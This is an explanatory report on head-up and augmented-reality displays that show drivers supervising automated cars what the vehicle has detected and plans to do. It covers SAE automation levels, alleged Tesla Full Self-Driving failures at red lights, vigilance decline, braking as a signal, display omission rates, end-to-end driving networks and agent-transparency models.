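# Showing supervisors what an automated vehicle sees and intends: head-up and augmented-reality displays, their benefits and their costs in attention

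## The supervisor's task and the displays meant to help

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves while the person in the driver's seat stays responsible for the driving. That person is a supervisor, who watches both the road and the car and steps in when the car gets something wrong. Carmakers and researchers have designed displays to help. Some show a small drawing of the surrounding traffic behind the steering wheel, and others project graphics that seem to lie on the road.

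When a car of this kind nears a red light at a junction and has not begun to slow, the driver can see the light but not whether the car has recognised it. The car may brake a little later than the driver would have, or it may carry straight on. If the driver brakes every time this happens, the automation is of little use, but waiting to see what the car does uses up the distance in which it could still stop.

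Tesla owners have described this situation to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which requires a fully attentive driver. In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA lists 18 complaints and one media report alleging that a car did not stop fully at a red light, did not stay stopped, or did not detect the signal and show it correctly on its screen. Some drivers added that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. One wrote that reacting a second later could have killed the family, and that only dashcam footage watched afterwards confirmed that the software had missed the light. These are allegations, but they show that the drivers wanted to know in time what the car had detected and what it would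 do next.

### Who supervises

The level of automation determines who is responsible for catching a missed red light. SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the vehicle drives everywhere without human help). The middle levels are the ones that matter for supervisors.

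At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver detects and responds to objects and events and corrects the system when it acts wrongly. SAE's definition assumes that a Level 2 system will fail to recognise some events. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system performs the whole driving task within set limits, for example in slow motorway traffic, and the person may look away. This person must take over when the system issues a takeover request, which SAE calls a "request to intervene", or when the vehicle obviously fails, as when a burst tyre pulls it to the left. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, bringing the vehicle to a safe stop if necessary, so the person in the driver's seat is a passenger.

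An automation level describes the feature in use at a given moment. In the same car, one person may therefore supervise on a city street, look away in a motorway jam and have to supervise again at the exit. The level does not depend on how people behave, so a Level 2 driver who stops watching still has the driver's role.

Under SAE's definition, a Level 3 user "need not supervise", so nobody is responsible for noticing a pedestrian the car has missed. Some researchers still ask Level 3 drivers to catch such errors in experiments. Their results apply at least as much to Level 2, where catching errors is the driver's job.

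Carmakers are backing away from Level 3 automation, which had seemed likely to free drivers from supervising. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW and Mercedes-Benz decided to leave their Level 3 systems out of updated models after high costs and weak demand. Liability also matters, since the manufacturer bears it while Level 3 is active and the driver bears it at Level 2. In the United States, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot had worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, according to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

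Mercedes-Benz's new priority is a Level 2 system, MB.Drive Assist Pro. It changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights in cities, but the driver must watch the traffic constantly, the Czech site Auto.cz reports in *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The company is still working on a faster Level 3 system. For now, though, supervisors who used to watch mostly lane markings and the car in front on a motorway must also watch signals, turning traffic and pedestrians.

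Test operators do similar work in vehicles that developers hope to run without a driver. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) cites a rider in a Tesla robotaxi who said an employee in the front seat had to intervene.

Remote workers have a different role from supervisors. SAE distinguishes remote driving, in which a person steers or brakes from a distance in real time, from remote assistance, in which the person gives information or advice while the car drives itself. The robotaxi company Waymo, in *Advice, not control* (2026), describes its remote staff as assistants who respond to requests from the car and do not monitor it continuously. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for the office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*,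 that its remote staff can also drive a vehicle at up to 10 mph.

If a car misses a red light and shows no sign of doubt, it will not request help, so a remote worker who waits for requests will not catch the mistake. The worker can also introduce an error. The same Senate report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Unlike a driver, a remote worker cannot check the display against the street outside, and at Waymo the signal takes a median of 150 to 250 milliseconds to arrive.

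### The displays

Five places for a display recur in the research and in cars on sale.

| Display | Where the image appears | What reading it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument panel | On a screen behind the steering wheel | A short look down |
| Centre screen | In the middle of the dashboard | A longer look down and to the side |
| Head-up display | Low in the forward view, as if floating above the bonnet | A shift of attention, with the head up |
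| Augmented-reality (AR) head-up display | On or beside the real object or road surface | Attention to graphics and road in the same place |
| Full windshield display | Anywhere on the glass | The same, over the whole view |

In a head-up display, a unit in the dashboard projects light onto the windshield, which reflects it towards the driver's eyes so that the image seems to float some metres ahead. An ordinary head-up display shows speed, navigation arrows or a status icon in a fixed spot.

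The AR version is harder to get right because its graphics must line up with things outside. To draw a box around a pedestrian, the system needs the pedestrian's position, the direction the car is pointing, and the position of the driver's eyes, since the box belongs where the line from eye to pedestrian crosses the glass. Even a one-degree error in direction puts a box meant for someone 50 metres away almost 90 centimetres to the side, which on a busy pavement may be on somebody else. The projected area also covers only part of the windshield, so a traffic light high overhead or a child at the far kerb can fall outside it. A full-windshield display would remove that limit, but while it is easy to build in a simulator, where the road is itself an image, it is much harder to build in a car.

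Any of these surfaces can carry a detection display, which marks what the car has recognised, or a planned-path display, which draws where it intends to go. Often they carry something much simpler, and even that can be hard to read. *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, an Engadget review, describes a car that signals hands-free driving by turning the hands on a green steering-wheel icon from green to grey. In bright morning sun the reviewer struggled to see the change on the head-up display, and the steering wheel hid the same icon on the instrument panel. This is one person's experience on one morning in one car, though the message was about as simple as such messages get.

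### Awareness, workload and trust

Situation awareness is one of the concepts researchers use to judge these displays. In the engineer Mica Endsley's standard model, it has three levels (unrelated to the SAE levels of automation): perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. A supervisor needs all three for both the road and the car. At the red light, the driver has to perceive the signal and whatever the display shows about it, understand that the car has not recognised the signal, and anticipate that the car will not stop. A driver who understands the junction very well can still fail at the third level if they have no information about the car.

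Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate a task they have just finished on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. It is easy to administer, but it relies on people remembering and judging their own experience accurately. A second method gives people an extra task while they drive or supervise, such as pressing a button whenever a small light comes on. Slow or missed presses suggest that the main task leaves little spare capacity. A third method uses eye tracking and bodily measures such as heart rate. These methods can give conflicting results, so a claim that a display "reduces workload" is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers used.

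In this field, trust is a person's attitude that the system will do what they need when they cannot be sure of it. More trust is not always better. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability, so the driver relies on the car on a clear road and doubts it at a confusing junction. Complacency is the behaviour of checking the system less than its real failure rate warrants. *Effect of NDRTs on Driver Behaviour Patterns During Silent Automation Failures*, a study of drivers who do other things while the car drives, lists complacency and high trust among the likely reasons people pick up their phones as automation increases.

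Experience alone is a poor way to learn that an automated car still needs watching. Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that a car misses one red light in 10,000 and its owner meets ten a day. On average the first miss comes after 1,000 days, or nearly three years. By then the owner has watched thousands of faultless stops, each one a reason to watch a little less. A display could correct this if it showed when the car was uncertain or had a near-miss. But three years of tidy, accurate graphics could just as easily make the owner more complacent.

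A takeover request tells the driver when to act, but only for problems the car has noticed, so the driver still has to keep watching. In a silent failure, the car does not recognise its error and makes no request; it cannot warn the driver about a pedestrian it has not detected. Engadget's reviewer met a mild example when the Mercedes failed to detect a fast-approaching car in the next lane and tried to move into its path, and the reviewer had to grab the wheel. At other times on the drive, the car suddenly prompted the reviewer to hold the wheel when little was going on.

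### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, showed this in the 1940s in experiments prompted by the problems of wartime radar operators. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether it also occurs in automated cars. Participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes, and their only task was to watch for hazards that the automation might miss. The hazards were cars that had stopped dangerously at intersections. As the drive went on, participants detected far fewer of them and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. Other researchers who cite the experiment report that it had 22 participants and that the detection rate fell by more than 30%.

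That is a small group, and a simulator holds no real danger to keep people alert. But the result has held up in later work by the same team. In a second experiment, drivers' ability to react to hazards fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to the trade magazine Auto Dealer Today, in *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019). Drivers also tire of watching the road in ordinary cars, but Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton found that vigilance declines more severely during automated driving (*Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, 2024).

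Why attention fails is less settled, and the answer matters for displays. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) emphasizes that a partially automated car on a highway gives the driver very little to do, and that this monotony wears down the ability to respond. Yet participants in the 2018 experiment rated their workload and stress as high, and found it an effort to keep watching when almost nothing happened. Both accounts may be right about different people, since supervising the car is tiring for drivers who follow the instructions and keep searching for hazards but easy for those who let their minds wander.

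Giving drivers something more to look at or do might help if their main problem is underload. *Boring and Demanding* examines whether a secondary task can keep drivers of partially automated cars alert. But if the problem is the effort of monitoring, each added box and line is one more thing to monitor. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists poor display usability, along with long hours and rare events, among the conditions that researchers have linked to the vigilance decrement, so a bad display could worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Even a good display could cause attentional tunnelling, in which the graphics hold the driver's attention while something happens in the scene behind them.

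Drivers' liking for a display, or their greater trust in a car that has one, is weak evidence that it helps them supervise. Studies need to measure whether people with the display catch more of the errors that the car fails to detect, or catch them sooner, than people without it, and how much attention the display draws away from the road.

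## What a supervisor can infer about what the car has seen

Without a display, a driver can infer what the car has seen only from how it moves. As the car approaches a red light, the driver can't tell whether it has seen the light until it brakes.

Suppose the car is approaching the light at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At a gentle 2 m/s², it must start braking 48 metres before the stop line. The driver could brake at perhaps 7 m/s² on a dry road and stop in 14 metres. But a person takes about 1.5 seconds to react, and the car travels another 21 metres in that time, so the driver must begin to respond at least 35 metres before the line. The car covers the stretch from 48 to 35 metres in about one second. In that second the driver has to see that the car is not braking and decide to step in.

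A supervisor may notice little in the first half-second of braking. A car braking at 2 m/s² loses less than 4 km/h in that time, so it feels much like a car that has not begun to brake.

A display could give the driver more time. If it shows how the car has read the light when the car is still 100 metres away, the driver has about 4.7 seconds before the car reaches the 35-metre point. This helps only if the driver looks at the display during those seconds and the display is right.

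These are assumed figures for one car on one road, and modest changes to them can remove the driver's second altogether.

| Situation | Car should start braking at | Driver must start responding by | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, as above | 48 m | 35 m | 1.0 s |
| 50 km/h, wet road, driver brakes at 5 m/s² | 48 m | 40 m | 0.6 s |
| 50 km/h, driver takes 2.5 s to react | 48 m | 49 m | None |
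| 50 km/h, car brakes at 3 m/s² | 32 m | 35 m | None |
| 30 km/h | 17 m | 17 m | None |
| 70 km/h | 95 m | 56 m | 2.0 s |

On slow streets, it is hard for a supervisor to tell in time, from the car's braking, whether it has seen a hazard. Braking distance falls with the square of speed, but the distance covered while the driver reacts falls only in proportion to speed. At 30 km/h, the car therefore normally starts braking at the last point where the driver could still react in time to stop.

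The car's braking style matters as much as the driver's alertness. A car that normally brakes at 3 m/s² starts braking after the driver's last chance to intervene, so a driver who waits to see what it does will always be too late if it fails. Tesla's system learns its braking style from examples of driving rather than following a written rule. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, explained that a car can brake early and smoothly or late and harder, and that the right choice varies with the situation and is hard to write in code.

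### Braking as a signal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two ways in which a robot's motion can be easy to read. Motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they already know the robot's goal, and legible if observers who do not know the goal can quickly work it out. One measure of legibility is the probability that an observer gives to the true goal after watching the motion so far. The team's experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict. When a robot arm reaches for the right-hand of two cups, the straight path is the predictable one, but swinging out to the right first shows sooner which cup the arm is reaching for.

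A car approaching a red light will either stop at the line or drive through. If it holds its speed until it is 48 metres away and then brakes, a driver who knows that it has recognised the light can predict its motion. Without that knowledge, the driver cannot tell from the motion before braking whether the car will stop, because a car that was going to drive through would have moved in the same way.

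Early braking makes it easier for a supervisor to tell whether the car has seen what it needs to stop for. If the car normally begins to slow at 80 metres, it needs to brake at only 1.2 m/s², and a driver who feels no slowing there has 3.3 seconds left to start braking and still stop in time. Braking this early adds about two seconds to each stop and probably makes some drivers behind impatient.

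Starting to slow even earlier could backfire. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), moderate exaggeration helped people understand a robot's motion, but beyond a certain limit it confused them and made them much less confident about the robot's intent. A car that starts slowing 150 metres before a light may pass that limit. The driver might think it is braking for something that is not there and press the accelerator.

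All this assumes that the car has recognised the light. A car that has missed a red light keeps its speed, as it would at a green one, and the driver can detect the failure only because braking has not begun where it usually does. This cue is reliable only if the car usually starts braking in the same place. Suppose again that the car misses one red light in 10,000. If one in ten of its correct stops begins later than 48 metres, a car that is not braking at 48 metres has missed the light in only about one case in 1,000. If one correct stop in 1,000 begins that late, it has missed the light in about one case in 11.

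In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the owner's manual chapter on its city-driving system, Tesla tells drivers never to predict when and where the car will stop or continue through an intersection, and warns that the car's behaviour "may appear inconsistent". The American edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* adds that the car can swerve suddenly even when conditions look normal and straightforward. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves, and these don't include how often the car behaves this way. Still, they give a driver no basis for deciding that a particular stop is late enough to be a failure.

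*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that a robot should make itself understandable mainly through its motion, before relying on displays. It should move smoothly and repeatably in normal conditions, and more predictably as uncertainty grows. Where motion cannot settle an ambiguity, the robot should yield or ask. This is sensible advice when the machine can measure its uncertainty, but nothing would trigger this caution in a car that misses a traffic light without registering any uncertainty.

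Like a display, legible motion could make drivers complacent. Studies cited in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found that such motion conveys intent better and can increase people's trust and sense of safety.

### Five links between the light and the driver

A display helps only if its graphics match what the car has recognised and is about to do. Five steps lead from the traffic light to the driver's decision, and any of them can fail. The table assumes a display that shows detected lights and the planned path.

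| Broken link | Example | On the screen | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| World to perception | Low sun blinds the camera to a red light | No light, or one of the wrong colour | Keeps its speed |
| Perception to display | The car has recognised the light, but the screen omits it | No light | Brakes normally |
| Perception to plan | The car has recognised the light but treats it as belonging to another lane | A red light, with a path running past it | Drives on |
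| Plan to motion | The car plans to stop, but the road is icy | A red light, with a path ending at the line | Slides over the line |
| Display to driver | The car has missed the light and the screen shows none, but the driver is not looking or misreads it | A usable clue that nobody uses | Keeps its speed |

At 100 metres, a driver cannot tell the first two rows apart, because in both cases the screen shows no light and the car has not yet reached the point where it would brake. The driver needs to intervene in only one of them.

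The third row is the most dangerous for a driver who has learned to trust the screen. A display that marks only detections shows the red light, just as it does before every normal stop, but the car drives on. The driver has seen the light displayed correctly and may have relaxed. The wrongly displayed lights in drivers' complaints to NHTSA are a different fault, which the driver can at least see on the screen.

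An older Tesla feature, *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, shows how a display can connect what the car has detected to what it plans to do. The car slows for every traffic light it detects, even a green one, and the screen shows a red line where it will stop. To continue, the driver briefly presses the accelerator, and the line turns grey. The car can follow another vehicle through a green light without this step. Tesla says that the car will not slow down or stop at an upcoming intersection if there is no red line, and that it is ignoring any light that looks faded on the screen, perhaps because the light belongs to an adjacent lane.

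Under these rules, a missing line or a faded light gives the driver a reason to brake, and the driver may notice it before the car's motion reveals a problem. The car also slows for green lights, so the driver can check its detection at junctions where a mistake would do no harm. But the feature is tiresome to use, and Tesla warns that stopping at a green light may confuse other drivers and cause a collision.

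The car will not stop if no line appears, but Tesla does not promise that it will stop whenever one does. The company tells drivers never to depend on the feature to decide whether to stop, and never to assume that the car can see a light just because they can.

Other displays are more ambiguous. *Traffic Light Recognition*, from the electric-car maker Fisker, tells owners that the screen may show nothing if the system cannot recognise a light or determine its colour. An empty screen could therefore mean that the car has not found the light, or that it has found it but cannot read it. At a junction with several lights, the display shows only the light for the car's own lane. This reduces clutter, but unless drivers check the colours, they cannot tell whether the car has matched the right light to the lane.

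Strange graphics are hard to interpret for the same reason. Futurism's *Video Shows Tesla Self-Driving System Mistaking Train for Procession* (2025) describes a video from a Tesla waiting at a railway crossing. On the car's screen, the passing train appeared first as lorries and then as a line of very long cars, which flickered in and out and sometimes strayed off the track. The driver had no way of knowing whether the car had misunderstood what was in front of it or had recognised a long moving obstacle but had no train graphic to display. The article itself raises the second possibility.

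### Why the car leaves the path on the screen

A planned-path display addresses the question that a detection display leaves open, but it has limits of its own.

What a supervisor can infer from the display depends partly on how far ahead it reaches. At 100 metres from the line, a car due to start braking at 48 metres will not do so for another 3.7 seconds. If the display covers only the next three seconds, it shows a car travelling at a steady speed, whether or not the car has recognised the light. The planned braking first appears at about 90 metres, which leaves the driver four seconds instead of 4.7. In general, a display that covers the next h seconds gives the driver h seconds more than the car's motion alone would. To do this, it must show planned speed as well as direction, because the path through a junction can be the same line on the road whether or not the car stops.

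The other limit is that the plan keeps changing. A typical planner works out a path for the next several seconds, the car follows it for a fraction of a second, and the planner then works out a new one from fresh sensor data. At ten plans a second and 50 km/h, the car moves 1.4 metres between plans. If a cyclist ahead begins to drift outwards, a planner that is working properly replaces the straight path with one that bends left and slows the car, so the car leaves the line that was on the screen a moment earlier.

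The path on the screen is a forecast of what the car will do if its assessment of the situation doesn't change. If the line moves and the car follows, the car has revised its plan, whereas in a fault the car would leave the line while the line stayed where it was. A driver may struggle to tell these apart, especially if the display lags. With a one-second delay at 50 km/h, the line shown was calculated when the car was 14 metres further back, so the car will seem to stray from it whenever the plan changes.

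Smoothing the line so that it does not twitch with each new plan can hide useful information. If the car's plan alternates between passing a parked van and waiting behind it, an unsmoothed line may jump between the two, and a driver who sees this has good reason to get ready. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends keeping replanning recognisable, which seems right for a supervisor, though it adds movement to the screen that they must watch.

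### What a missing box means

When a display draws boxes around the things the car has detected, a pedestrian without a box would seem to be someone the car has missed. That conclusion is safe only if the display rarely leaves out things the car has detected.

Suppose the car misses one object in 10,000 and the display fails to draw a box around one in 100 of the objects the car detects. Out of a million objects, the car misses 100, which get no box, and detects 999,900, of which 9,999 get no box either. The driver therefore encounters 10,099 objects without boxes, and the car missed only 100 of them, about 1%.

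If m is the share of objects that the car misses and d is the share of detected objects that the display omits, the chance that a missing box signals a real miss is

m / (m + (1 − m)d).

This chance reaches one half only if the display is as reliable as the car's own detection, omitting no more than one detected object in 10,000. Above that rate, harmless omissions outnumber the dangerous ones.

A missing box still gives the driver reason to raise the estimated chance that the car has missed a given pedestrian from one in 10,000 to one in 100. That is high enough to justify watching the pedestrian closely and moving a foot to the brake. But a driver who passes 100 relevant objects on each trip will encounter about one missing box per trip and one real miss in every 100 trips. Over a few months, the driver will see the car handle some 99 unmarked objects without difficulty before a real miss,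 so a missing box may no longer feel like a reason for caution.

The chance that a missing box means the car has missed the object also depends on conditions. If low sun makes the car miss one object in 100 while the display's own omissions stay the same, that chance is about half, and the driver would need to take a missing box far more seriously at sunset than at noon. The calculation also assumes that the display omits objects at random. If it tends to omit the ones the car is least sure about, the chance is higher than calculated here. Drivers cannot know whether the display does this without help from the manufacturer.

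A driver can notice that a pedestrian's box is missing only after spotting the pedestrian and looking for the box. The display therefore helps least when both the car and the driver have missed the pedestrian. Researchers have deliberately left out boxes in simulators to see how many drivers notice.

### When one network does the driving

The calculation assumes that "detected" has a clear meaning. It does in many automated cars, where one program finds the objects around the car and lists their positions and speeds, and a second program uses the list to plan a path. If the display uses the same list, a pedestrian shown on the screen is also in the data used to plan the path.

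Most of Tesla's competitors keep perception, planning and control separate, according to Elluswamy's account in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Tesla has dropped this division and uses an end-to-end system, in which a single neural network turns camera images directly into driving commands. In a second talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy explained that only two outputs, the next steering command and the next acceleration, drive the car. The network does not have to produce a list of objects first.

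It can still produce one as an extra output. Elluswamy described such outputs for vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, as well as explanations in ordinary language, which engineers use to find out how the system interprets a scene. In his 2025 talk he called everything except the control actions "auxiliary".

The scene on the display can therefore come from a different output than the one that steers. The two outputs share much of their internal processing, but one is trained to report the correct colour of the traffic light and the other to drive well, and neither goal forces them to agree every time. The traffic-light output might correctly report a red light while the driving output gives more weight to the car in front, which is going through. To the driver, this is again a break between perception and plan, but there is no list of objects in between where anyone could look for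 the fault.

Elluswamy reasonably argues that the extra outputs help the network learn the right actions and let engineers trace a car's mistake back to what the network missed or misinterpreted. Because the outputs share so much, they probably agree nearly all the time, which is very useful to an engineer with a recording and a week to study it. But a supervisor needs them to agree in the rare moments when the driving is wrong, and ordinary driving provides very little evidence about those moments.

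Tesla dropped the list because passing information from perception to planning that way loses detail, including how uncertain the system is about each object, according to Elluswamy. Displays become harder to interpret for the same reason. His example is a car that crosses into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, a judgment that depends on the whole scene. Boxes on a screen could not show a supervisor why the car did this, even if every box were correct.

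Researchers are trying to restore this connection. In *Hint-AD*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a system that describes a car's driving in words, using the driving model's own intermediate results for perception, prediction and planning. This required an extra network component, which suggests that explanations do not match the driving model unless someone designs them to. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a model that is easier to interpret and also committed fewer infractions than the leading entries on a benchmark in the driving simulator CARLA. So, at least in simulation, making a model more interpretable need not make it drive worse. Neither result shows that a driver could use the information in the second or two available at a junction.

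### What Tesla has documented

Before its latest software, Tesla acknowledged in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* that the on-screen drawing "may not be a holistic representation" of what the system takes into account. The company adds that highlighted objects are the ones the system is actively responding to, which gives drivers at least a partial view of the plan. The Cybertruck edition also describes a blue line that shows the driving path. *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, from the owners' site Not a Tesla App, agrees that the drawings do not correspond one-to-one to what the car can detect and use, but maintains that Tesla has kept the two close. As an example, it describes how the screen came to show unidentified objects as a generic pile of debris, which helps a supervisor distinguish an object the car cannot identify from empty space.

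In November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of the software, which replaces this drawing with Reality View, a more realistic visualization that looks like video from a drone following the car. According to the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), a single generated visualization replaces "all of the explicit model signals". Tesla says Reality View lets drivers see and control what the system is planning to do.

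Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026) details chief executive Elon Musk's explanation of how Reality View works. One network, the encoder, processes the camera images 18 times a second. A model with about 3 billion parameters uses the result to drive, and a separate model with about 1 billion parameters uses it to draw. The drawing model is a diffusion model, which generates a plausible picture by removing noise step by step. It starts each time from the previous picture with noise added.

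The display and the driving system use the same underlying data, but the model that produces the picture does not steer the car. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, in *Tesla, otomobillerinde 1 milyar parametreli yapay zeka modeli çalıştırıyor*, concludes that the car may have detected an object even if it is missing from the screen. Conversely, the screen may show a pedestrian to whom the driving model has given no weight. Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View'* (2026) calls the new view a poor replacement for the old one and reports that even Tesla owners are confused about which objects the car sees. The article is scornful and gives no count of confused owners, but its technical point agrees with Musk's description.

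The picture also arrives late. TechRadar's *Tesla rolls out new 'Reality Mode' update in FSD v15* puts the lag at around one second, while Teslarati's reviewer calls it a fraction of a second. Musk expects to cut it by roughly 35%. If TechRadar's figure is right, a driver at 50 km/h sees the scene as it was 14 metres earlier. A light that the screen should show at 100 metres appears at 86 metres, which leaves the driver 3.7 seconds instead of 4.7. A driver who looks at the screen only to check whether the car has started to brake loses the entire second.

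Neither the release notes nor Musk's explanation gives a figure for how often the picture and the driving model disagree, or how often the picture omits a pedestrian or shows a traffic light in the wrong colour. The online manual pages describe the earlier drawing, and Tesla's *About this Owner Information* refers owners to the copy on the car's touchscreen for information that matches their software.

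TechRadar describes blue lines and chevrons that show the car's intentions, but Tesla has not explained whether these path graphics come from the driving model or whether the drawing model generates them with the rest of the picture. If they come from the driving model, a driver could learn something from them even when the surrounding scenery is wrong. But if the drawing model generates them, the screen could show a plausible stop at a red light that the car is about to run.

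## The design options for showing the car's internal state

Designers of most experimental displays assume that the driving software works in stages. It detects what is around the car, predicts what other road users will do, plans a manoeuvre, and controls the steering, accelerator and brakes. Each stage produces results that a designer can show. In an end-to-end system like Tesla's, the same graphics have to come from extra outputs, which may not match how the car drives.

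| What the display shows | Typical graphics | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Boxes, tinted outlines, icons of lights and signs | Has the car seen the pedestrian? | Will it give way? |
| Prediction | Arrows or symbols on other road users | Does it expect the pedestrian to cross? | What will it do about that? |
| Plan | The car's path, speed and stopping point | Does it intend to stop at the line? | Is it stopping for the light or for something else? |
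| Control | Brake lights and indicators on a drawing of the car | Has it begun to brake? | Will it stop in time? |
| Confidence | Colour, transparency, a widening cone | Is the car unsure? | If it is sure, is it right? |
| Reasons | A flashing object, a symbol, a few words | What is it reacting to? | What has it ignored? |

### From detection to control

In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) overlaid graphics for detection, prediction and planning on a video of a drive through the busy centre of Ulm, Germany, as if they were on the windshield. The detection graphics used semantic segmentation, in which software assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Pedestrians and cyclists were coloured red, other vehicles blue and signposts yellow. A tint can show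 slightly more than a box, because patches or flicker along a person's outline suggest that the software is detecting the person unreliably.

The head-up display in *Building Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) labels objects, even trees and lamp posts, with their distance in metres and, where available, their speed. The labels show drivers that the car has measured something but give them little chance to check the measurement. A car can recognise a pedestrian and still misjudge the distance, and few drivers could tell at a glance that "42 m" ought to read "50 m".

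The Ulm video showed the software's predictions as a circle above each person's head: dark blue if it predicted they would cross, light blue if it predicted they would stay on the pavement, and yellow if it could not predict either. Two shades of blue with opposite meanings seem a poor choice for something a driver must read in a fraction of a second. But showing predictions is useful. If the car has detected a man at the kerb who is about to step out, but predicts that he will stay there, a light blue circle would show the driver the mistake, whereas a box around him would look reassuring.

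A circle marking another vehicle does not show whether it will drive on, turn left or right, turn round or stop. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, therefore drew each vehicle's expected path. Because the car can predict the movement only of something it has detected, the path also confirms detection. However, it adds a second set of lines to the road, which the driver must distinguish from the car's own.

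The Ulm video showed the car's plan as a row of arrows on the road ahead. Arrows show direction well but speed poorly, so a supervisor approaching a red light would learn more from a path that ends at the stop line.

Control is the simplest stage to show. *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level* (2021) describes a display in which a small model of the car turns on its brake lights and indicators whenever the real car does. This can confirm gentle braking before the driver feels it, but it gives no warning before the braking starts.

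Designers can add the car's confidence to any of these graphics. To show uncertain paths, Colley, Speidel and their co-authors tried a single line, a double line marking the vehicle's edges, and a cone that widens with distance, and varied the colour and transparency. They ruled out blurred lines, which might look like a fault in the display, and lines of varying thickness, which soon cluttered a scene with many vehicles. Colour conveyed uncertainty best in their first experiment. They warn that people easily misread percentages.

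Colley, Rädler and their co-authors argue that tinting detected objects already conveys uncertainty, because anything the car fails to detect stays untinted. As with missing boxes, this holds only if the display almost never leaves out a detected object. Explicit confidence graphics have a different weakness, which is that they can show only the uncertainty the software registers.

The reasons for the car's actions are the hardest part of its internal state to convey quickly. *Building Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a display that flashes the relevant object shortly before the car acts, so that the driver can connect braking, for example, with the cyclist who caused it. A flash takes far less time to understand than a sentence. But it also draws the driver's eyes to a hazard the car is already handling.

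### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

Designers often sort these options with a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, were concerned with soldiers who work alongside robots. They define transparency as an interface's ability to help the operator understand an automated agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. They divide the information into levels modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness:

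- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. At a junction, this could be "red light detected, stopping".
- Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it has considered, such as "this light applies to my lane, and the road is wet".
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely success is and how uncertain the forecast is: "I will stop one metre before the line, unless the van pulls out".

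The levels are kinds of information, and an operator doesn't need to master one before using the next. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough. This suits a driver who has only a second or two to decide and no time to follow the car's reasoning.

The agent transparency model was not designed to separate what a car perceives from what it intends to do, the two facts that matter most at a red light. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which updates the model, describes a supply-carrying robot whose Level 1 display includes both what the robot perceives around it and its current goal. In a car, detection boxes and the planned path would therefore both belong to Level 1, although showing only one can mislead a driver.

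Researchers also number the levels differently. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) puts sensor readings at Level 1 and planned actions at Level 3. A planned-path display is at Level 3 in this scheme but Level 1 in the other, so a claim that "Level 3 transparency" helps drivers means little unless the reader knows what was on the screen. *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which applies the model to cars, adds that the system should communicate how certain its predictions are.

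Chen and colleagues expect transparency to lower trust when it reveals that the system is unreliable. They judge a display by whether the operator accepts the system's correct actions and overrides its mistaken ones. A display that made drivers more accepting of everything would lead them to override fewer correct actions but also to accept more mistaken ones. They also expect workload to rise as operators have more information to read, although a well-integrated graphic can offset part of the increase.

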